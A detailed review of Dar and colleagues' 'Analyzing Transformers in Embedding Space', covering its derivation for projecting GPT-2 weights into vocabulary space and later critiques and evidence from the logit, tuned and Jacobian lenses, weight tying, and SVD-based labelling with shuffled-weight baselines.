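# Guy Dar's "Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space": reception, criticism and follow-up

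## What the paper claimed and what evidence it gave

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* is a paper on the interpretability of language models by Guy Dar, Mor Geva and two colleagues at Tel Aviv University and the Allen Institute for AI, first released in September 2022. It proposed a way to translate every weight of a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and most later language models, into a ranked list of words using only matrix multiplication. The method is a form of static interpretation, meaning that it analyzes the weights directly and needs no input text. Most interpretability methods instead run a model on example texts and study the resulting numbers, which takes a lot of computation and supports conclusions only about those texts.

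### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 splits text into vocabulary items, or tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and its embedding matrix, E, holds one vector for each. In GPT-2 medium, the model used in most of the paper's experiments, each vector has 1,024 numbers, and the vectors for a text pass through 24 layers. The vector for a position in the text after a given layer is called that position's hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the same matrix E to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

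Each layer has two modules that compute updates and add them to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Researchers therefore speak of a residual stream, a running sum of vectors that each layer reads from and adds to.

The feed-forward module processes each position separately and consists of neurons, each with two vectors, a key and a value. The module takes the inner product of the key with the incoming hidden state and applies a nonlinear function to determine how strongly the neuron fires. It then scales the value by that strength and adds the result to the residual stream.

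The attention module carries information between positions. GPT-2 medium has 16 attention heads in each layer, 384 in all. Each head has four weight matrices, which act only in pairs and so can be multiplied into two. The query and key matrices form the QK matrix, and the value and output matrices form the OV matrix, which Dar and colleagues write as VO. For hidden states x and y at two positions, the number x·W_QK·yᵀ determines how much weight the first position gives to the second. The OV matrix turns the hidden state at the attended position into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

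Two earlier methods had already translated hidden states and feed-forward values into words. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens. Dar (2022) retells the reasoning behind it in a blog post also called *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. A hidden state often changes little from one layer to the next, so one can treat an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one, multiply it by E, and get the model's provisional prediction at that layer. Geva and other colleagues extended the idea to feed-forward values in papers of 2020 and 2022. The model adds these vectors to the hidden state, so a value multiplied by E should also give a list of words, perhaps all animals or all names, and the experiments supported this. Elhage and colleagues analyzed attention weights in 2021, but only in small networks with two attention layers and no feed-forward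 modules. Feed-forward keys and the attention weights of full-size models still had no such interpretation.

### The derivation

The model adds values to the residual stream, but it uses keys only by taking their inner products with hidden states. Dar and colleagues therefore needed a way to rewrite inner products in embedding space, their name for the space with one coordinate per vocabulary item.

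Let E′ be a right inverse of E, meaning a matrix for which EE′ = I, the identity. One exists whenever the vocabulary is at least as large as the hidden state and E has full rank. For a hidden state x (a row) and a weight vector y (a column), it follows that

x·y = x(EE′)y = (xE)(E′y).

The first factor, xE, is the logit lens applied to the hidden state, which gives one score per vocabulary item. The second factor also has one number per item. "Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space" argues that if the first is a meaningful list of words, the second should be too, since the model's computation amounts to comparing the two lists item by item.

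For example, a model might have hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three items, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden state (2, 1) has scores of 2, 1 and 3 for these items, and its inner product with the key (0, 1) is 1. The standard choice of right inverse, the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, turns that key into the list −1/3, 2/3, 1/3. Multiplying this list by the scores item by item and summing gives −2/3 + 2/3 + 1, which is also 1.

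The same insertion works for attention. A head's OV matrix maps a hidden state to a vector in the residual stream, so multiplying by E′ on the input side and by E on the output side gives a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary item. Each entry measures how strongly attending to one item promotes another. The QK matrix has a hidden state on both sides, so the inverse E′ is applied on both, and the entries measure the affinity between pairs of items. For GPT-2, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so in practice only the largest are listed.

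| Weight | Exact projection | Projection in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value v | vE | vE |
| Feed-forward key k | kE′ᵀ | kE |
| OV matrix | E′·W_OV·E | Eᵀ·W_OV·E |
| QK matrix | E′·W_QK·E′ᵀ | Eᵀ·W_QK·E |

"Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space" also breaks each attention head's OV and QK matrices into sums of outer products of two vectors, with 64 products per matrix in GPT-2 medium. It calls these vectors subheads and projects them individually, like feed-forward keys and values.

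The algebra would hold just as well if E were replaced with a random full-rank matrix, but the resulting lists would be gibberish. The lists' meaning therefore depends on the premise that xE is meaningful for the hidden states of every layer, that is, that all layers use the coordinates of the output layer. Dar and colleagues took this premise from the residual-stream view and earlier work on hidden states and values.

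They also simplified the model by leaving out biases (constants that the layers add) and LayerNorm, which rescales each hidden state to a standard mean and variance before a module uses it. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm once more before the final multiplication by E, so an exact projection would include it. The authors found that weights gave good lists without LayerNorm and applied it only when they projected hidden states. The derivation also requires the step from the last hidden state to the scores to be linear, a single matrix multiplication. The authors list this requirement as a limitation because whether a model meets it depends on how developers built and trained the model.

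### Why the transpose took the place of the inverse

The right-hand column of the table differs from the middle one because it uses Eᵀ, the transpose of E, instead of the exact inverse. The reason for the change is that readers look at only the top 20 or 50 of the 50,000 scores, and an inverse that is exact over the whole vocabulary can be useless once the rest are dropped. This happens in the toy case, where the hidden state scores highest on the third item and the pseudo-inverse's list scores highest on the second, so keeping only the largest entry of each reduces their product from 1 to 0.

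Dar and colleagues therefore required more than an inverse. They wanted the product of xE and the projected y to stay close to x·y even when each keeps only its k largest entries in absolute value and the rest are set to zero. To test this, they drew 300 random vectors from a normal distribution, computed the exact and approximate products for every pair at k = 1,000, and measured how well they agreed by cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement. The transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10. With k between 10 and 500, the transpose also did better on feed-forward values, while the two were about level on actual hidden states. At much larger k, up to 30,000, the pseudo-inverse did better, as it must at some point because it is exact when no entries are set to zero.

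Theory offers some support for replacing the pseudo-inverse with the transpose. If the entries of E were independent random numbers with mean zero, EEᵀ would be close to a multiple of the identity, with a relative error of around one over the square root of the vocabulary size, or about half a percent for GPT-2. A constant multiple does not affect a ranking. But trained embeddings are concentrated in some directions, so the case for the transpose rests on the measurements, which are less clear-cut in other models. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse's score zigzags as k changes and is higher than the transpose's for most values of k. Dar and his coauthors still preferred the transpose there because it was more predictable.

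The identity in the derivation justifies using E′, but the published word lists for keys and attention matrices were made with Eᵀ. In the toy case, the transpose turns the key into 0, 1, 1, and multiplying this by the hidden state's scores gives 4, while the model computes 1. A list made with the transpose may still have the right words at the top, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### The evidence from GPT-2

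The most striking examples come from the attention heads. Dar and his co-authors computed the OV table for all 384 heads of GPT-2 medium, chose some heads by hand, and printed the 50 strongest pairs for each. One head in layer 18 links women's names such as "Anne" and "Marie" with "women", "actresses" and "girl". Another in the same layer has pairs made up almost entirely of Canadian terms, such as Winnipeg, Ottawa, Calgary and the CBC. A head in layer 19 pairs "Whilst" with "realise", "colour", "aluminium" and dozens of other British spellings, and one in layer 20 pairs prepositions with words that follow them ("on" with "behalf", "during" with "periods"). In the QK tables, a head in layer 0 pairs "East" with "Middle" and "al" with "et".

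Patterns this specific are hard to attribute to chance. But the examples were hand-picked, so they don't show what share of the 384 heads have such patterns, and even some of the chosen lists are untidy. One from layer 12 starts with "perished" and "died", then pairs "skelet" with "independence" and "Dise" with "itta".

For the feed-forward module, Dar et al. did sample at random, but from a filtered pool. They compared the top 100 items of each key with the top 100 of its value and kept only the pairs that overlapped by at least 15%, which was about 5% of all pairs. In the printed examples, each key and its value share a clear theme, such as months, hands and fingers, electrical signals, or thoughts and dreams. Given the filter, that agreement was bound to appear, and the examples carry no information about the other 95% of pairs.

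Dar and colleagues partly filled this gap by measuring all pairs. For each layer, they computed the Jaccard index of the two top-100 lists (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both). True pairs overlapped more than pairs shuffled within the layer, but the overlap was small. The chart for feed-forward keys and values has an axis that ends near 0.08, or about 15 shared items out of 100, and the one for attention queries and keys ends near 0.02, or about four.

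"Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space" also uses the embeddings to search for feed-forward values. It averages the vectors of a few seed words and ranks all the values by their inner product with the average. The seeds "cm", "kg" and "inches" led to a value in layer 20 whose word list includes percent, hours, miles, pounds and kilometers, and "horse", "dog" and "lion" led to one whose list is full of animals. Because the ranking favors values that score high on the seeds, the seeds are expected to appear in the lists, and the informative part is the other words.

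One experiment did run the model on text, to test whether the static lists relate to what happens during a computation. Dar and his co-authors fed GPT-2 medium 60 movie reviews from the IMDB dataset. At every position and layer they projected the most active weight vectors and counted how many of the hidden state's top 100 items appeared in at least one of the vectors' top-100 lists. They then repeated the count with a hidden state drawn at random from the whole set. The matching hidden state gave higher overlap, and they concluded that the active weights mirror the hidden states "at least to some extent". That qualification is apt, because the charts' axes end at about 0.30 for feed-forward values, 0.25 for attention outputs, 0.20 for attention values and 0.14 for feed-forward keys. Even in the best layers, then, the active weights account for roughly a third of the hidden state's top items,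 and for keys about a seventh. Feed-forward values and attention outputs, which have the longest axes, are also what the layer adds to the hidden state, so some of their overlap should come from the addition alone.

The last test within a single model concerned fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrow task. The authors trained the top three of the 12 layers of GPT-2 base, together with a new classification layer, to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. They then subtracted the old weights from the new and projected the differences. Many of these gave words like "amazing" and "masterpiece" at one end and "incompetence" and "pointless" at the other. The authors sampled four difference vectors per layer from each group of weights and judged by eye how many showed a relevant pattern:

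| Weights | Readable differences, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward keys | 12 |
| Attention values | 12 |
| Attention queries | 10 |
| Attention keys | 7 |
| Feed-forward values | 0 |
| Attention outputs | 0 |

The samples are small and the judges knew what they were looking for, but the split is too sharp for either to explain. The theory would suggest the opposite result, because feed-forward values and attention outputs are the weights that write to the residual stream, and they can be multiplied by E without an inverse or transpose. Dar and colleagues called the result curious but did not pursue it further.

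### How strongly the authors put it

"Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space" makes its strongest claim when it says that "one can view Transformers as operating implicitly in the embedding space". If so, the weights of different models with the same vocabulary become comparable. Dar and co-authors used this to match the layers of separately trained models and to stitch part of one model onto another. They added that their evidence for the vocabulary view does not rule out other factors in the computation. Dar was more guarded in the November 2022 blog post, which answers the question of whether a transformer's workings translate into operations on words with "at least partly, Yes" and warns that the method should not be expected to be "bulletproof".

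The paper's description of itself also varies between versions. The September 2022 text has the phrases "theoretical analysis" and "ample evidence for its validity". A later revision keeps both phrases in its abstract but adds the limitation that most of the work focused on GPT-2. The authors attribute this focus partly to shortcomings in the framework at that stage and partly to clarity of presentation. Dar, Geva and colleagues published the work in July 2023 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. The published abstract appears in two wordings. The conference's page still has "theoretical analysis", while Dar and colleagues' entry in an Israeli research catalog has "conceptual framework".

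## Do all layers use the output coordinates?

Dar's word lists depend on the premise that a direction in the hidden state means the same thing at every layer. The main objection to the paper is that nothing in training guarantees this. GPT-2 multiplies only its last hidden state by E to score the next token, so training fits E to the last layer. A vector that scores high for "tax" might stand for something else in layer 5, as long as later layers convert it before the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models, says the logit lens depends on the same premise, that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

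### Where the logit lens fails

Evidence that some layers may not use the output coordinates predates Dar's paper. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT*, the original logit lens post, about trying the lens on other models. The lens extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3 by the research group EleutherAI.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic measurements six months after Dar's paper, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They aimed to correct the logit lens for hidden states, not to rebut Dar, whose paper they cite as one of several that apply the lens to weights. But Dar's premise is the same as the logit lens's, so their measurements bear on both.

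They found that the lens also fails on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and on OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of each model's layers, the lens's top prediction is often the input token rather than a plausible next word.

The lens is also biased, giving some vocabulary items too much probability on average. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging the lens's predictions and the model's final predictions over a dataset, then computing the KL divergence between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the final predictions of two EleutherAI models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, were only 0.0068 bits apart, even though the second is 75 times larger.

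A third measurement was of the covariance of hidden states, which is how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with extreme variance dominate the covariance from layer 4 on. With those coordinates removed, covariance matrices become steadily less similar as the distance between layers grows. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift. Drift alone is weak evidence against Dar's premise. An early hidden state mostly holds information about the current word and a late one about the next word, so the covariance would change even if every direction kept its meaning.

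### The tuned lens

A stronger test is whether changing the coordinates makes the hidden states easier to read. The final hidden state is the sum of an intermediate one, h, and everything that later layers add, and the logit lens in effect sets those additions to zero. Belrose and colleagues replaced this with a trained correction for each layer ℓ, which they call a translator. With vectors written as columns, the tuned lens is

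TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ).

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of what later layers add, and the matrix A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and chooses A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize

E[ KL( final prediction ‖ TunedLens_ℓ(h) ) ],

the average divergence between the model's own final prediction and the lens's. The target is what the model predicts rather than the word that actually follows, so the translator has no incentive to learn facts about language that the model lacks. Each translator starts as the identity, which makes it a plain logit lens, and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

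The tuned lens consistently predicted the model's output better than the logit lens, including in GPT-2, and had much less bias. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In a causal check on Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues erased directions from the hidden state one at a time. The directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to most affect the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

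These results count against the strict form of Dar's premise, but they show that the layers' coordinates are closely related. A single linear map and a constant recover much of the final prediction, and a translator trained on one layer usually works on its neighbors with a small loss. When Belrose and colleagues deleted layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, they found that only the first was crucial and that removing any other barely changed the model's performance. That would be hard to explain if neighboring layers used incompatible coordinates.

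### Direct and total effect

Whether drift makes a word list wrong depends on what the list is supposed to describe. Suppose hidden states have two numbers, and the embeddings of "dog" and "tax" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A feed-forward value in an early layer adds (0, 1) to the residual stream. A later neuron has the key (0, 1) and the value (1, −1), so it fires on this vector and adds (1, −1). The result is (1, 0), and the model outputs "dog".

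Projecting the early value gives "tax", while a lens that accounts for the later neuron gives "dog". Both are correct, because the first reflects the value's direct effect on the scores and the second reflects its total effect, which also includes how later layers react to it.

Projection has a good defense for weights that write to the residual stream, namely feed-forward values and the output side of OV matrices. Their output stays in the sum until the end, so multiplying it by E gives its direct contribution to the scores, apart from the final LayerNorm. That holds for any model whose last step is linear, however much its coordinates drift between layers. But this defense covers only direct effects. Many later modules can use a vector written in an early layer, so its direct effect may be a small part of its total effect. The defense therefore does not support Dar's statement that transformers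 operate in embedding space, which is about the computation as a whole.

Reading weights also avoids one of the logit lens's problems. A value v is a change to the hidden state h, and the translated change is A(h + v) + b − (Ah + b) = Av. The constant b cancels, so a word list made from v is affected by the part of the lens's error that A corrects but not by the part that b corrects.

### Weights that read need a different correction

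A feed-forward key adds nothing to the residual stream, so it has no direct effect on the scores. It responds to hidden states as they are at its own layer. To express it in output coordinates, one has to preserve its inner product with those hidden states, and the same translator will not do that. If h becomes Ah, then

h·k = (Ah)·((Aᵀ)⁻¹k),

so the key must become the inverse transpose of A times k. This is the same step as Dar's insertion of EE′, with A in place of E.

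Suppose that the later layers in the example also turn (1, 0) into (1, 1). Then A has the columns (1, 1) and (1, 0), and a key (0, 1) in the early layer can be read in three ways:

| Reading of the key (0, 1) | Result | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | (0, 1) | "tax" |
| Translated like a value, Ak | (1, 0) | "dog" |
| Translated as a key, (Aᵀ)⁻¹k | (1, −1) | "dog", and against "tax" |

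The hidden state (1, 0) does not activate the key, since their inner product is 0. Translation turns the state into (1, 1). Its inner product with (1, −1) is still 0, but its inner product with either (1, 0) or (0, 1) is 1. Only the inverse transpose, which gives (1, −1), preserves the key's behavior.

The distinction matters where layers stretch some directions more than others as well as rotating them. If A were a pure rotation, it would equal its own inverse transpose. In their appendix on weights, Belrose and colleagues apply the same translator to keys and values, so their scores for keys do not test the correction that keys need. An OV matrix needs the inverse transpose on its reading side and A on its writing side. A QK matrix only reads, so it needs the inverse transpose on both sides.

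By this argument, drift should damage the lists for keys more than those for values. In Dar's fine-tuning test, however, the changes to keys were readable but the changes to values were not. That test covered only the top three layers, where little drift can occur, so something else must explain the result.

### One embedding matrix for two jobs

GPT-2's embeddings are tied, so the model uses the same matrix E at input and output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that the shared matrix is mostly suited to its output role. Tying may therefore support Dar's premise less than it seems to, even though the residual stream starts and ends in the same coordinates.

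They compared models with tied embeddings to similar models with separate input and output matrices. They fitted the best linear map between each pair of matrices and measured the average cosine similarity of the two vectors for each token:

| Tied model | Model with separate matrices | Similarity to its output matrix | Similarity to its input matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 0.719 | 0.525 |
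| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | 0.637 | 0.507 |

The likely cause is an imbalance in the training signal. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from its use at the output. Multiplying the gradient from the input side by five made the matrix only slightly more like an input matrix. After 10,000 steps, its similarity to the separate input matrix was 0.222, compared with 0.216 without the multiplication. They trained each setting only once, and the two OLMo models had somewhat different training data.

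This favors Dar's method for values, since the method needs E to represent output words well. However, tying the matrices did not bring the early layers closer to the output. Even with a tuned lens, the tied OLMo-1B was about 9.2 bits from the final prediction at the input layer, against 7.0 bits for the untied model, and the gap narrowed only gradually over the following layers. Lopardo and colleagues caution that later layers may compensate for the difference.

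Tying does make a reading weight's list accurate in one place, layer 0 of GPT-2, because the hidden states entering that layer are the token embeddings plus information about position. The table Eᵀ·W_QK·E therefore describes what a layer-0 head computes on its real inputs, apart from position and LayerNorm, with no inverse and no assumption about later layers. Dar's layer-0 head that pairs "East" with "Middle" is an example.

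In models with separate matrices, this reading would require the input matrix, while values would still require the output matrix. The choice of matrix matters because the two have almost no similarity in the untied OLMo-1B before alignment (0.012) and only moderate similarity after it (0.574). Many larger models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, have separate matrices.

### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens is imperfect evidence about coordinates because its training rewards any map that predicts the model's output. If a "tax" vector in layer 10 tends to occur in texts where the model predicts "dog", the translator can learn to map it to "dog" even if the later layers never use that vector to make the prediction.

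Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured the effect of the later layers themselves. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses derivatives. For a hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, the Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in the final hidden state, at the same or a later position t′, per small change in h. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, averaged it over positions and 1,000 text samples:

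J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t.

The J-lens then reads J_ℓ h in place of h, which estimates the vector's total effect, averaged over many contexts. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity. In the two-dimensional example, J equals A, so the J-lens reads (0, 1) as "dog".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked whether each lens ranked that concept near the top at any layer. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens did best on all six sets of prompts and the tuned lens did worst. For a question that requires identifying the planet Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before about 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".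 The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onward and mostly skipped the intermediate steps.

Plain projection does fairly well in the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice, and its readings converge with the J-lens's from about 62% of the depth upward. In the first third of the model, none of the lenses gives meaningful readings. There the tuned lens's matrix A is close to the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from b. Since b cancels for weights, a tuned lens would hardly change the word lists of early values in such a model. The J-lens would change them greatly, since its vectors there are nearly orthogonal to the logit lens's, but it might not make them readable.

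The J-lens has a further problem with keys, because correcting a key requires inverting J. In early layers, the lens's vectors lie in a low-rank subspace, so J has no usable inverse there. Both lenses also need text to train or fit them, so applying them to weights loses part of the appeal of a static method.

Two theoretical papers examine what the average means. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved that if hidden states had a normal distribution, J would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of later final states from h, so a causal measurement and a correlational one would agree. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from non-normality and nonlinear layers both shrink toward the output, and Yan and colleagues use this to explain why the J-lens fails in early layers.

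Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real hidden states are far from normally distributed, with a few extremely large values. They also point out that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged. If later layers turned a vector into "dog" in half of all texts and into its exact opposite in the other half, the average would be zero, even though the vector affected the output in every text. The J-lens therefore favors directions whose effect is similar across contexts. A fixed word list for a weight has the same limitation, since no single list can describe an effect that depends on the text.

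### Is GPT-2 a favorable case?

An independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. It compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the small model, the logit lens's median rank for that token stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in early layers. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text samples instead of 30 made little difference.

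Much of this agrees with the original paper. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. They called this "a feature rather than a defect", because they built it to find intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 experiment did not test for. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to dismiss because it averages over effects on later positions. On GPT-2 medium, adding a multiple of the identity to J, which gives the direct effect more weight, improved its next-token readings. At layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, however, reports a successful replication of the core claims on a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

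GPT-2 seems to be one of the models on which projection works best. Belrose and colleagues write that the simple logit lens "works reasonably well for GPT-2", in contrast to GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. Tied embeddings can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-Neo-2.7B has them too. A commenter on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* suggested that GPT-Neo is unusual because its developers trained it without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but offered no test of the idea. Good lists from GPT-2 are therefore weak evidence about other models.

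Dar's choice of layers may also have helped. The clearest OV examples all come from layers 18 to 20 of a model with layers numbered 0 to 23, while the untidy "perished" list comes from layer 12, about halfway up. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens and the J-lens largely converge at a relative depth similar to that of the clearest examples. A few hand-picked heads can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with a premise that holds well in the upper layers and less well below.

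## Do the word lists mean anything? Inspection, labelling and random baselines

Dar's hand-picked OV tables don't show how many of a model's weights have readable word lists. Beren Millidge and Sid Black, of the research company Conjecture, addressed this question in a forum post in late 2022. They credited the paper with the idea of projecting weights into words, but after trying its code they called the headline results "quite cherrypicked" and wrote that most neurons seem to mix several topics.

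The criticism is fair, but Dar and colleagues had disclosed how they selected their examples. Millidge and Black gave no count for neurons, so their remark about "most" of them is an impression from using the code.

### From neurons to singular vectors

Millidge and Black kept Dar's projection but applied it to different vectors. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix M into a sum of simple parts:

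M = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

The a's are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and so are the b's. The numbers s, the singular values, run from largest to smallest. For a hidden state x, written as a row, the matrix computes

xM = s₁(x·a₁)b₁ᵀ + s₂(x·a₂)b₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far x points along a reading direction a, multiplies the result by s, and adds that multiple of b to the output. The matrix therefore amplifies the directions with the largest singular values most.

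Millidge and Black interpreted a matrix by taking its singular value decomposition, multiplying each singular vector by the embedding matrix E, and listing the top tokens. This works for any singular vector that is the same size as a hidden state. An OV matrix has such vectors on both its input and output sides. The feed-forward input matrix, which holds the keys, has them only on its input side, and the feed-forward output matrix, which holds the values, has them only on its output side.

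In one head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, the lists for separate singular vectors contained words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The list for a head's first singular vector usually contained only very common words. Flipping the signs of both a and b leaves the sum unchanged, so Millidge and Black read both ends of each list. In another head in the same layer, one list had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other.

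For attention heads, singular vectors are preferable to Dar's subheads for a mathematical reason. A head's OV matrix is a product W_V·W_O, and for any invertible 64-by-64 matrix R, (W_V·R)(R⁻¹·W_O) is the same product. Changing R therefore changes the subheads without changing the OV matrix, its singular vectors or what the head computes.

That argument does not apply to feed-forward neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual keys and values distinct units of the model's computation. A singular vector of the input matrix combines thousands of keys into a direction that is not the key of any single neuron.

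### Labels from people and from GPT-3

To find out how many lists are readable, Millidge and Black labelled the first 40 singular vectors of the feed-forward input matrix in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. Labelling these 960 directions took about six hours. They accepted a list if roughly 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and rejected mixtures of themes and doubtful cases.

The share of accepted lists rose almost steadily with depth. In the later layers, about 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors were judged highly interpretable, while in layers below about 5 most were unreadable. Among the ranked vectors, the first mostly held common words or punctuation, the middle ones were clearest, and themes became less clear at lower ranks.

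They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each feed-forward block in GPT-2 small, medium and large. One prompt asked for a shared theme or a statement that there was none, and a second asked GPT-3 to check the answer. A direction counted as interpretable only if GPT-3 named a theme and then confirmed it. About 70 to 80% of directions qualified in each model, and the share often rose from 40 to 50% in early blocks to 80 to 90% in late ones.

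GPT-3 probably accepted too many of the word lists as meaningful. Millidge and Black acknowledged that it tended to report themes that weren't there and that the second prompt only partly corrected this. They had no set of correct labels to measure the error against. They also noted that GPT-3 accepted about the same share of lists at every rank, including the first, which conflicted with their own labels because they had found mostly common words there.

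The prompt may explain some of the conflict. One of its worked examples is a list of 15 items that includes "the", "and", "a" and several punctuation marks. The answer supplied is that most are prepositions, but only five are. The checking prompt also accepts "verbs" as a theme. GPT-3 was therefore following examples that would have failed the stricter human rule.

As a control, Millidge and Black applied the projection to random matrices and saw no themes, which makes it unlikely that the good lists are accidents. But they reported no GPT-3 labels for random matrices, so the share of false positives in the 70 to 80% is unknown.

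The method had much less success with QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggested that these often implement rules that don't depend on meaning. For example, some heads attend to whatever token followed an earlier copy of the current one. Such a rule applies to almost any word, so the matrix's singular vectors would have no theme even if the projection were accurate.

In GPT-2 medium, the feed-forward output matrices also had fewer readable vectors than the input matrices, which matches the unexplained split between keys and values in Dar's fine-tuning test. But GPT-2 small and large showed no clear difference.

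### Objections to singular vectors

A commenter on the post objected that singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. For example, a matrix that doubles every vector in a plane has singular values of 2 and 2, and any two perpendicular directions can serve as its singular vectors. If the embeddings of "dog" and "tax" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), one choice is a separate vector for each word. Rotating those two vectors by 45 degrees gives one vector with both words at the top and another with "dog" at one end and "tax" at the other. When the singular values are close but not equal, a little noise in the weights can cause the same rotation.

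The commenter had seen a graph in which nearly all of an OV matrix's singular values looked the same. The authors replied that the graph was misleading because it included the drop to zero after the 64th value, which flattened the differences among the first 64. When they plotted only those 64, the values fell roughly exponentially, and none seemed close enough to its neighbors to cause the problem.

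The reply rules out the possibility that the values are nearly equal across the whole matrix, but it does not measure how stable the vectors are. Even if 64 values fall exponentially by a factor of ten, neighboring values differ by less than 4%. Mixing usually blurs themes, so it casts more doubt on the unreadable lists than on the readable ones. A vector that looks meaningless could be a blend of two clear ones, and some apparent opposites could arise in the same way as "dog" and "tax".

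Other commenters pointed out that SVD cannot return more vectors than the matrix's rank, which is 64 for an OV matrix in GPT-2. A model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them only nearly perpendicular directions. The authors agreed, but suggested that if related concepts have similar directions, a singular vector may be a useful average of them. They also conceded that their method could not rule out that the model uses combinations of several singular vectors.

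Later work gives the method some support for attention heads. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) wrote that earlier studies had assumed this alignment without sound justification. They demonstrated it in a model whose features they could observe directly, and showed theoretically that it should occur under a range of conditions. In real models, they found evidence that only a few singular directions account for a head's attention to a given position, which is an indirect sign of alignment. Alignment with features is not quite enough for Dar's method, though, because a singular vector may match a feature exactly and still give a poor word list if the feature does not lie along the output coordinates.

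A third objection, from a commenter, was that the lists from early layers might reflect simple statistics about how often each word occurs in each document. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, applies SVD to a table of these counts and also produces themed lists. The control with random matrices does not answer this objection, because it shows only that the weights contain learned structure of some kind.

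### A comparison with shuffled weights

Belrose and colleagues provided a numerical baseline in an appendix to the tuned lens paper. In place of human or GPT-3 judgment, they used an automatic score. They looked up each of a list's top k tokens in BPEmb, a separate set of pretrained embeddings for word pieces, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

I = (1/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢ·eⱼ

Here eᵢ is the BPEmb vector of the i-th token, scaled to length 1. Lists of related words score higher. The sum also pairs each token with itself, which adds the same 1/k to every list. Belrose and colleagues found that the score agreed with human judgment in most cases. It rarely passed a meaningless list, but it sometimes missed grammatical patterns.

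For the baseline, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the numbers but destroys their arrangement. The baseline turned out to be essential. In Pythia 125M, a small EleutherAI model, shuffled weights scored about 0.069 with the logit lens but between 0.116 and 0.153 with the tuned lens. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, makes lists look more coherent even when the weights contain nothing. Only the gap between real and shuffled weights is informative:

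| Vectors projected | Gap, logit lens | Gap, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| OV, left singular vectors | 0.0047 | 0.0076 |
| OV, right singular vectors | 0.0469 | 0.0510 |
| QK, left singular vectors | 0.0048 | 0.0063 |
| QK, right singular vectors | 0.0476 | 0.0502 |
| Feed-forward input matrix, singular vectors | 0.0056 | 0.0030 |
| Feed-forward keys | 0.0175 | 0.0302 |
| Feed-forward output matrix, singular vectors | 0.0037 | 0.0033 |
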